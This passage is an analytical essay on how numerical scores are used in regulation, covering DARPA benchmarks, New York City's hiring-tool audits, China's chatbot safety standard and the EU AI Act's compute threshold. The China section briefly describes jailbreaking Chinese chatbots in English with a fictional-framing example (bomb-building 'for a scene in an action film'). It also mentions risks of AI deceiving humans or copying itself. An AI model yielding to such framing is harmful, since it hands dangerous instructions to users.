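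So the DARPA scores were good evidence that a system transcribed a certain kind of speech better than another system or its own version from the year before. They were much weaker evidence that a system was ready for a particular job. Comparisons were mostly enough for DARPA, which was choosing research to fund, but not for the pharmacy regulator.

Researchers kept treating a high score as a mark of good work without checking all these assumptions. Campolo sets aside whether the rankings are valid and asks why researchers accept them. He argues that a shared benchmark reduces theoretical disputes, because rivals who disagree about how intelligence works can still agree on whose system has the lowest error rate. Each record improves slightly on the last, and the steady succession makes the ranking seem legitimate and leads people to expect another record. When systems approach the maximum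 score, researchers design a harder test and start setting records on that. "State of the art", which once described a whole field, has come to mean first place in the current ranking.

Machine learning researchers now rarely take a new technique seriously unless it beats the best existing score. Church and Hestness still think the field is better off than when the highest-paid person's opinion settled arguments, but they fear "mindless metrics" and complain that reviewers reward numbers more than insight. Church, who helped revive data-driven methods in the 1990s, remembers wanting only "a seat at the table" and regrets that those methods now leave little room for others. Pierce had asked for clear knowledge as well as honest results, and researchers can honestly report record scores without explaining why any of the systems work.

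## New York City's hiring audits: a published ratio with little enforcement

DARPA used test scores to help decide which research to fund. New York City requires some employers to publish a score for their hiring software, but nobody has to base a decision on it. The City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using certain hiring tools until an independent auditor has calculated how often the tools favour applicants of each sex and race. It was the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial software.

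The distrust behind the law came from civil rights advocates, who had pressed the city for years to regulate algorithms, starting with the ones its own agencies used. They feared that hiring software would repeat old discrimination in ways applicants couldn't see.

### What the law requires

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to give an applicant a score, a classification or a recommendation. It covers every stage of hiring and promotion, from early screening to the final choice. An employer that uses such software to sort résumés therefore needs an audit even if a manager decides whom to hire.

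The duty falls on the employer, not on the company that makes the tool. An auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. The auditor can't have helped build or sell the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. (China's rules for chatbots, by contrast, let providers test their own systems.) The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

The employer must then post a summary on its website that gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants and the results for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race the auditor didn't know. It must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice before using such a tool. They may ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

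The law does not define a failing result. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces it, wrote in its 2023 answers to common questions that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". Other laws against discrimination still apply. The fines are for missing audits, postings and notices. They are up to $500 for a first violation and from $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

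### The impact ratio

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group with the highest rate.

Suppose a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men for an interview. The women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75, and the men's is 1.

US employers have long compared such figures with the "four-fifths rule". *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes the federal guideline, under which agencies generally regard a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Adverse impact means that a practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. At 0.75, the tool in the example falls below this threshold. The threshold is only a rule of thumb, so an employer may be able to justify a lower ratio, and a higher one doesn't protect the employer from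 every claim. New York adopted the federal calculation without the threshold.

If 10,000 men and 10,000 women applied, a tool that picked 40% of them at random would almost always have an impact ratio above 0.95, but its choices would not help the employer identify who could do the job. A useful tool might have a lower ratio, for example if a smaller share of the women than of the men had a required licence. With only 100 applicants in each group, the random tool's ratio would fall below 0.8 about one time in five.

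Many tools score each applicant and leave the employer to set the cutoff. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants, and divides those shares instead. But few employers interview half of their applicants. The last two rows of the table show one invented tool, first as an auditor would measure it and then as an employer with 20 interview slots would use it.

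| Tool | Men | Women | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects for interview | 40 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.75 |
| Selects at random | about 4,000 of 10,000 | about 4,000 of 10,000 | close to 1 |
| Gives scores: people above the median | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Same scores: the 20 highest | 15 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 0.33 |

The scoring tool's published ratio would be a perfect 1.00, even though male applicants would be three times as likely as female applicants to get an interview.

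### What employers and auditors still decide

Employers decide whether the law applies to them. The Council wrote that it covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DCWP's rules narrowed this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose an employer gives the score 40% of the weight, an interviewer's opinion 45% and references 15%. It doesn't need an audit, but it would need one if it swapped the first two weights, even with the same software. Nobody outside the company can see the weights, and many employers probably couldn't state them exactly.

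Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, calls this a loophole and explains that the law doesn't cover employers as long as human managers play the predominant part in the decision. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) blame industry lobbying for narrowing the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt.

Auditors have choices too. They must normally use records of real applicants, which may come from several employers that use the same tool. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, they may use test data instead, but DCWP has not defined statistical significance and sets no requirements for test data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

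An auditor may also leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In one of DCWP's own worked examples, a tool screens the résumés of 2,571 people, and only the ratio for Native American women is below 0.8. The tool selects 7 of the 17 who applied. They are less than 1% of the applicants, so the auditor could omit the one ratio that looks bad, though the summary would still have to give their number and selection rate.

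The exclusion makes sense because ratios for tiny groups are mostly noise. In DCWP's other example, a tool scores 168 people for "culture fit", and three of the four Pacific Islander men score above the median. The four men make up 2.4% of the total, which is too large a share to exclude. If one of the three had scored slightly lower, the group's impact ratio would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.67.

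### What researchers found on employers' websites

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues looked for audits about four months after enforcement began in July 2023. They recruited 155 Cornell University students to search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had posted both. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent warehouses or restaurants.

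If an outsider finds no audit or notice from an employer, the employer may be breaking the law, but it may also use no such tool, have decided that its tool is exempt, or have sent its notices by email. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the outsider can't tell whether there is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company that used such tools elsewhere had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

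Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which is suspiciously good. Employers may have bought fair tools, or those with bad results may have chosen not to publish them. Groves and colleagues found some support for the second explanation when they interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. According to Wright and colleagues, people in those interviews reported that many tools, if not most, have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Another employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. The two research teams share two members, and nobody outside can check what auditors say about unpublished results, so this evidence is weaker than two independent findings. But employers do have a reason to withhold bad results, because a rejected applicant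 can use a published ratio of 0.7 as evidence in court. Breaking the city's law for a whole year would cost at most $547,500 in theory, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

Nine of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed described the four-fifths rule as a flawed target that they had to address because their clients needed it. The rule has become a pass mark in practice, although the law sets none. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor.

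### Missing applicants and invented scores

Gerchick and colleagues, a team of six that includes two researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union, spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 116, in 44 reports. Of the audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This contradicts the earlier study less than it seems to, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53%.

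The larger collection shows how little the ratios can support. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the sex or race of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could move the results. If a tool selected *s* of the *n* known members of a group, and *x* more applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

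*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

Both limits assume that all the unknown people belonged to the group. The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit that it selected them all. In the example of 30 women and 40 men, 20 applicants of unknown sex would put the women's rate anywhere between 25% and 41.7%. If the men's rate stays at 40%, the women's impact ratio could be as low as 0.63 or slightly above 1. Under the lower-limit assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could test might be below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

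About 16% of the reports used test data. For some of these, the auditor had a computer generate applicants' scores at random, and one test set gave every group exactly the same selection rate. The ratio from such an audit has no clear connection to how the tool treats people. Auditors also disagreed about which group's rate to divide by. More than half of the audits contain an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the divisor is the highest rate.

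### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes the review in detail. They write for DCI Consulting, which produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected and would gain business from stricter enforcement.

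The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials at DCWP and two other city bodies, read DCWP's procedures, and called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints. They also reviewed DCWP's evaluation of 32 companies that had published audits and found 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies posted the results. DCWP had found very few. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide from a compliance vendor, gives DCWP's count as one.

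The potential violations are unproven, and the gap partly reflects how closely each office read the documents. But the state auditor found 17 of them among just 32 companies, all of which had published something, so reading published audits properly would have been an easy place for DCWP to start. The comparison doesn't cover employers who published no audit, and Wright and colleagues consider those employers the larger problem.

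The complaint system worked badly. Most of the test calls never reached DCWP, and most did not enter its records as complaints about hiring tools. A helpline worker told one caller to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. DCWP received very few complaints, and it could easily have concluded that the public was satisfied when the helpline was broken. Applicants also have trouble complaining about a tool if the employer hasn't told them it uses one. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

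DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had too few resources to do more than follow up complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to give clearer instructions for complaints, keep better records, get technical help from the city's technology office and read audits more closely. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's view that the law allows DCWP to look for violations on its own initiative, but Wright and colleagues had understood that the law gives the department no such powers.

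### What changed in 2026

New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), the city's main legislative step that year, requires a study and a published report on how algorithmic tools, including those covered by the 2021 law, affect employees. DCWP tells people on its web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, that they can report an employer that used a tool without the required audit. The Comptroller had found this kind of guidance lacking.

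The department has changed more. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. DCWP has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and algorithmic decisions are among Levine's early concerns. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The firm sells legal advice and is only forecasting enforcement, though the increases in budget and staff have already happened. As of mid-2025, Gerchick and colleagues had not heard of any enforcement action under the law.

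### Whether the ratio won anyone's trust

The people who distrusted hiring software still distrust it. Early news reports said the law would make companies prove their software was free of sexism and racism, but later ones said it had "largely failed". The researchers closest to the civil rights groups that wanted regulation are now among the law's sharpest critics. None of them measured ordinary applicants' trust directly, but the Cornell students couldn't find most of the documents, and the ones they found explained too little to help anyone decide whether to apply.

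Sellers of the tools seem to have benefited more from the ratio, since a number can make a product look somewhat more respectable without persuading its critics. Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor that said its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, although the public version of the audit didn't report how many applicants were in each group. One auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

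This does little to undermine Porter's thesis. In his account, a number calms suspicion because it limits the discretion of the person who decides. The Corps of Engineers could lose a dam over a ratio of 0.98, while a New York employer with an impact ratio of 0.58 may carry on as before, at least under this law. The city took almost no discretion away from employers, and it let them decide whether the law applied to them. The accuracy account fits no better, because the law doesn't require a test of whether a tool picks good workers. Nor does it require an impact ratio for the human recruiters who would otherwise do the job, so an applicant can't tell whether avoiding the software would make discrimination more or less likely.

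Defenders of the law reply that publication is a first step. When the law passed, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich said in NYU Tandon's *New York City to require bias audits of AI-type HR technology* that it supported informed consent, which had been "utterly lacking", and gave everyone a chance to work out how to do bias audits. Wright and colleagues partly agree, despite their criticism. They think the law is most likely to help by making employers pause, measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them, and at least one employer told them it had stopped using such tools in the city. The critical studies also depend on the law, since without it there would have been no audits to collect.

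The defenders also regard weak enforcement as a separate fault that a better-funded department could correct without changing the ratio. They are right about much of this, since DCWP could fine employers that post nothing, reject audits by people with a financial interest, and answer its phone. But most of the problems with the numbers come from choices the law allows, which even strict enforcement would not prevent. An employer may give the software slightly less weight than an interviewer, and an auditor may measure at the median or leave out a small group.

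Wright and colleagues suggest giving employers less say over whether the law applies to them and setting a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. With a minimum, a low ratio would have some consequences, and honest employers would no longer be publishing evidence against themselves while those that publish nothing risk little. But employers near the minimum would have a stronger reason to choose favorable data, and a tool that picked people at random from a large pool would pass.

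## China's generative AI standard: pass marks under a strong state

China's standard for chatbots and other generative AI sets a pass mark, unlike New York's hiring law. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in April 2025, and it took effect on November 1, 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is a full English translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

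The standard is hard to explain by Porter's claim that officials turn to strict rules when their authority is weak. Chinese companies are far less able to challenge their internet regulator than American railroads were to challenge the Corps of Engineers, yet China uses pass marks.

### Thirty-one risks and three pass marks

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, or promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, for example by gender or ethnicity. Five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy. The last two, grossly inaccurate replies and useless ones, apply to services with stricter safety needs, such as medical information.

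A company tests its model with three banks of questions.

| Test | Smallest bank | Smallest random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of replies | 2,000 questions | 1,000 for human checking and 1,000 for automatic checking | At least 90% of replies acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

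A reply is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks, and at least 90% of replies must be acceptable. Users will probably see bad replies less often than the one in ten this allows, because the test questions all concern the listed risks, which most users seldom ask about. The 90% rule also applies to the model's output before any filter has blocked or changed it.

A chatbot that refused every question would pass the first refusal test but fail the second, so a company can't pass both through caution alone. The content test doesn't penalize refusals, because a refusal normally contains none of the listed risks and would count as acceptable.

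Even the limit on refusals could allow a model to refuse every question on one subject. The bank of questions that the model should answer has to cover 13 topics, including China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", with at least 20 questions on each. A model that refused all 20 questions about the political system and answered the other 480 would have a refusal rate of 4%, which is within the limit.

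Most of these numbers come from TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024 that CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). It also had a clause telling companies to pay attention to long-term risks, such as AI that deceives humans, copies itself or helps to make biological weapons. The 2025 standard leaves that clause out.

### A recommendation attached to a legal duty

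The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which is not legally binding. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer of the 2024 draft for the newsletter ChinaTalk, the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise expected the standard to become binding in practice. The Interim Measures of 2023, a regulation that seven government bodies issued together, legally require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the 2024 document as setting a clear standard for that assessment.

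Only the 90% rule is in the main text of the 2025 standard; the refusal limits and the sizes of the question banks and samples are in an appendix. The Chinese original (State Administration for Market Regulation, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求*, 2025) labels the appendix as informative, so on paper a company could test its model in another way. The 2024 document expressly accepted other measures if the company could prove they were equally effective.

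CSET lists 41 organisations that drafted the standard. Twenty-three are companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, so companies tested against the standard helped write it. The other drafters are mostly universities and state bodies, including a research institute of the police ministry. One drafter belongs to NetEase, which also sells other companies help with meeting such requirements.

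### Who asks the questions

The company writes the questions, runs the model and marks the replies. It may hire an outside assessor instead, but Bit Wise's industry contacts said almost nobody had done so by 2024. Under the 2024 document, the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal matters had to sign the report.

DARPA's speech laboratories also ran their own tests, but a neutral agency chose the recordings. The Chinese standard also lets the company choose the test questions. It suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retest it, but does not require them to keep the final test questions out of this training. A model could therefore pass because its developers had trained it on the test questions.

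The authorities then do their own testing. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies from the Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau, describes the procedure. The company submits its test questions, blocked-keyword list and other documents, along with accounts that let officials use the model with and without its extra moderation. The provincial internet office reviews the documents and tests the model. If it is satisfied, it passes the case to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which reviews everything again and issues a filing number. If a company fails, it changes its model or documents and resubmits.

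### Sampling error

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 randomly chosen replies are acceptable, or 90%. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, which gives a range of about 88.1% to 91.9%. The model passes because the standard makes no allowance for this margin.

Luck matters most near the pass mark. A model that would give acceptable replies to 89% of the questions in a very large bank has about a one in six chance of reaching 90% on a random sample of 1,000. A company that tested the model on five separate samples would have about a 60% chance of passing at least once, and the standard doesn't limit repeated attempts.

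The refusal tests are less precise because the samples are smaller. A model that refuses 285 of 300 questions scores 95%, but its true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 92.5% to 97.5%.

### The choice of questions

The appendix requires the main bank to have at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums fix the subjects of 1,130 questions, and the company can choose the subjects of the remaining 870. It could make all of these mild questions that almost any model would answer acceptably.

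| Part of the bank | Questions | Acceptable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Core values and discrimination | 850 | 714 (84%) |
| The other 14 risks | 280 | 235 (84%) |
| Freely chosen | 870 | 870 (100%) |
| Whole bank | 2,000 | 1,819 (91%) |

The model in the table fails by six percentage points on the required questions but passes overall. The shortfall is about three times the margin of sampling error, and it would be just as large if the company tested every question in the bank.

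A larger question bank makes the problem worse. Bit Wise reports that NetEase advises developers to write 5,000 to 10,000 questions. In a bank of 10,000, the quotas still account for only 1,130 questions, so a model could give unacceptable replies to 1,000 of those and still reach 90%.

The total score also doesn't show where the failures are. A model could fail all 50 questions on each of four risks, such as terrorism, ethnic hatred, separatism and false information, and score exactly 90% if it got everything else right. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this, but it would need much larger quotas of questions. If a model gives 18 acceptable replies to 20 questions about privacy, its true rate of acceptable replies could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

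Officials can limit padding because they receive the question bank, which should be representative according to the appendix. But someone has to decide whether 870 mild questions are representative, and the standard has no formula for deciding this.

### Censorship and measurement

Much of the first group of risks consists of content that China censors for political reasons. Chinese chatbots refuse to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and a model that answered frankly would risk failing. Bit Wise calls political censorship the bottom line of the standard, and notes that the keyword list and the questions that models should refuse cover only the first two groups. CSET's introduction to its translation of the draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, likewise says the main aim is to prevent content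 that the Communist Party finds objectionable, including pornography and hate speech as well as criticism of the Party's monopoly on power.

This objection concerns the test's purpose, and a more accurate test would only make the censorship more effective. The faults in the measurement are separate, because the same quotas and 90% pass mark would hide the same failures even if all 31 risks were ones that nearly everyone wants to avoid, such as exposing private information.

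The combined score covers both political content and user safety. A censor cannot tell from a score of 91% across 31 risks whether the chatbot will keep to the Party's position, nor can a parent tell whether it will encourage a child to self-harm.

### Outside tests of models that passed

Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) lists DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot among the services that had completed filing by March 2025. Researchers outside China have examined such models, but none has published a comparison with the companies' official scores.

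Filed chatbots seem to do what the government wants on political content. For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders asked three Chinese chatbots the same sensitive questions in simplified Chinese. It found that all three kept strictly to the official position on the political system, ideology and territorial claims.

Results on other risks are mixed. In the Wall Street Journal article *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule*, Woo (2025) reports that researchers found Chinese models safer than American ones by some measures. The Chinese models produced less violence and pornography and were less likely to steer people towards self-harm. But Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Woo that Chinese chatbots can be easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their restrictions, in English. A user might, for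 example, ask how to build a bomb for a scene in an action film.

The official test could easily miss this weakness. Bit Wise notes that it uses plain questions and answers, with no attempt to trick the model. The final standard requires companies to monitor for attacks, but the pass marks don't depend on how the model responds to them. The question bank must also cover every language the service supports, but the standard sets no minimum number of questions for each, so a company could write nearly all of them in Chinese.

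Chinese researchers have built harder tests. Yang and colleagues tested 19 widely used models on M3-SafetyBench, which has more than 170,000 items and includes jailbreak attacks. They found large differences between models on different kinds of risk, which a single pass rate does not show.

Woo also reports that much of the censorship vanished when American researchers downloaded Chinese models and ran them on their own computers. This is hard to reconcile with the 90% rule, which is supposed to apply to the model before filtering. Companies may release different versions abroad from those they file. The test questions may also be easier than the researchers', or officials may care mostly about what the filtered service shows users.

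### What officials decide beyond the score

A company must pass its own test to be approved, but passing does not guarantee approval. The CAC also runs tests, and it does not publish the criteria for them. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process in 2024. They described repeated rounds of testing and adjustment until officials were satisfied, under procedures that kept changing. They gave conflicting accounts of whether provincial offices ran tests or only forwarded documents. One lawyer said a company can't formally fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again, although some may be stuck in this cycle for a long time.

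Scholars have disagreed about whether this is a registration or a licensing system. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices. Sheehan argued that officials treated registration as a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. Later evidence supports Sheehan, at least for public chatbots, because officials test those models before release and can keep them offline.

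Even with published pass marks, a company may not know why it failed or how to pass. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a Financial Times report from July 2024 in which an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou says officials came to its office to do the audit. The company failed at first, for a reason that "wasn't very clear", asked other companies for advice, and passed on the second attempt after months of "guessing and adjusting". This is one anonymous account from before the 2025 standard, but nearly all the standard's numbers were already public in the 2024 document.

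Provincial offices often want scores above the published minimums, according to NetEase, which advises companies to show a refusal rate of at least 97% where the minimum is 95%. NetEase profits when companies worry about compliance, so its advice may be overly cautious.

The CAC's power extends well beyond filing. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin, reports that the first phase of a clean-up campaign dealt with more than 14,000 rule-breaking AI products. By the end of October 2026, only 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications built on filed models had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Most of the products in the campaign therefore can't have been filed or registered.

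### Why a strong state uses pass marks

The Chinese score restrains companies much more than officials, since the CAC can refuse to approve a chatbot even if it scores 98%. Porter would expect a strong authority to keep its discretion in this way, as the French engineers did. The case fits his thesis, but the thesis doesn't explain why China published pass marks at all.

A defender of Porter could reply that the Chinese government is weaker than it looks. Woo describes a leadership that fears AI could threaten Party rule and has listed AI with earthquakes and epidemics in its national emergency plan. But if fear of critics makes a state weak, almost every government is weak, and Porter's thesis explains very little. Some evidence also counts against this reading. In a study of Chinese AI policy since 2017, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Beijing tightens ideological control when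 it feels strong and loosens it when it worries about growth.

The scores also don't seem intended to reassure the public. The CAC publishes the names of filed services, and products must display the name and filing number of the model they use, but users don't see the model's scores. The CAC asks them to trust its approval, much as Americans once trusted the word of the Army engineers.

Saving officials' time is a better-supported explanation. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 446 new filings in 2025, about 37 a month. September and October 2026 had 133, about 66 a month. A lawyer had already told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up. When companies must test their own models first, they do much of the checking and remove obvious failures before an official sees them.

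Companies also gain a target, which may be why so many of them helped to write the standard. In August 2024 the head of the CAC promised to improve the filing process and lower its cost to businesses. Woo reports that specialised agencies now help companies to pass, which suggests that the test has become predictable enough to prepare for. But NetEase's advice suggests that officials often didn't accept the published pass marks, as they would have if they had wanted full predictability. The city of Beijing's internet office instead offers companies one-on-one guidance, which GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) credits with shortening the process.

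National numerical requirements may also help the central government control local officials. Local governments want AI companies, and Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) advertises that the city has more than 200 filed models, 30% of the national total. An office competing for such totals has a reason to approve weak applications, which is harder to do when there is a national minimum and a second review at the national level. This would be an example of Porter's distrust inside a strong state, between the central government and its local offices. The evidence is indirect, however, and provincial offices that demand more than the minimum seem more afraid of blame from their superiors than eager to raise their totals.

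Distrust of companies is easier to document. Bit Wise cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who thinks companies may use forbidden training data and hide it from the regulator. Signed reports and stored question banks give officials evidence to use against a company if its chatbot later causes a scandal. A common number might also help the seven bodies behind the Interim Measures work together, but there is no record of a quarrel between them like the one between the American dam agencies.

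The CAC probably cares about accuracy, but the companies' scores contribute little to it. Officials can question a model directly through the test accounts, with and without its filters, and they repeat the testing even when a company reports a pass. They appear to use the company's score to decide whether an application is ready to examine, and then to rely on their own judgment to decide the application.

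## The European Union's computing threshold: legal certainty from a proxy

Chinese companies test a finished chatbot, but in the European Union a company may have to report a model to the authorities before training begins. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, puts extra duties on the makers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task. The law presumes that such a model carries systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or ten million billion billion.

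The maker of a model above the computing threshold must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against intruders. These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive body, could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

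### The rule and the ways around it

The Act uses a count of operations as a proxy for a vaguer test. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's official text as of July 27, 2026, classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Officials applying that definition directly would have to decide which models are the most advanced and how to compare them, so the Act also presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

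The definition depends on how a model compares with others, whereas the threshold is an absolute number. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that "most advanced" does not mean a fixed level of ability. A model can therefore stop qualifying because others have overtaken it, even though it is no less dangerous than before. The threshold, which was still 10²⁵ in July 2026, stays the same until the Commission changes it, as it must when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

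Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a company has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the computing threshold or the company learns that it will. It may argue at the same time that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The company must supply the evidence, which can include actual or forecast benchmark results, and its duties continue while officials consider the case. It can't argue that its safeguards make a highly capable model safe.

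The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, a law firm's copy of the relevant annex, lists seven criteria:

- the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model)
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computing used in training
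- the kinds of input and output
- benchmarks and other evaluations of capability, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users.

The annex has no formula for combining the seven criteria. In Grove and Meehl's terms, the threshold is a mechanical rule and designation is a clinical judgment. The European Commission says in its answers to common questions that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. A company that disagrees with its designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

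### Counting the operations

For many language models, the Commission accepts a simple approximation:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *C* is the number of operations, *P* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 is made up of about two operations per parameter when the model processes a token and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the model.

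The first two models in the table are invented. The figures for the other two are those that DeepSeek and Meta published.

| Model | Parameters used for each token | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller invented model | 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Larger invented model | 120 billion | 15 trillion | 1.08 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
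| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it uses only a small part of them for any one token. Putting all 671 billion into the formula would give 6 × 10²⁵, about 18 times the real count and well over the threshold. The guidelines limit the formula to "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token, so DeepSeek's lower figure is the right one.

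A company can also calculate the number of operations from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. With the chip speed and 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in one of its examples, 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in just over 23 days. An inspector with access to a company's records could calculate the figure both ways and compare the results. Outsiders usually can't, because many companies keep the size of their models and training data secret.

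The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, a margin wider than the gap between the two invented models. The smaller one, reported at 9 × 10²⁴ operations, might actually have taken 1.17 × 10²⁵, and the larger might have taken 7.6 × 10²⁴. An honest company could therefore be on the wrong side of the threshold without breaking any rule on estimation.

Somebody also had to decide which operations count. If a company has a model write 100 training examples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100, unless the examples are publicly accessible. That exception apparently applies even if the company published them itself. Failed experiments and safety tests don't count either.

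### Less computing for the same ability

The number of operations was a fair guide to a model's ability while most developers used similar methods, but better methods reach the same ability with fewer operations. If the operations needed for a given ability halved every year, for example, a company could match the larger invented model a year later with 5.4 × 10²⁴ operations, and the law would not presume that the new model posed a systemic risk.

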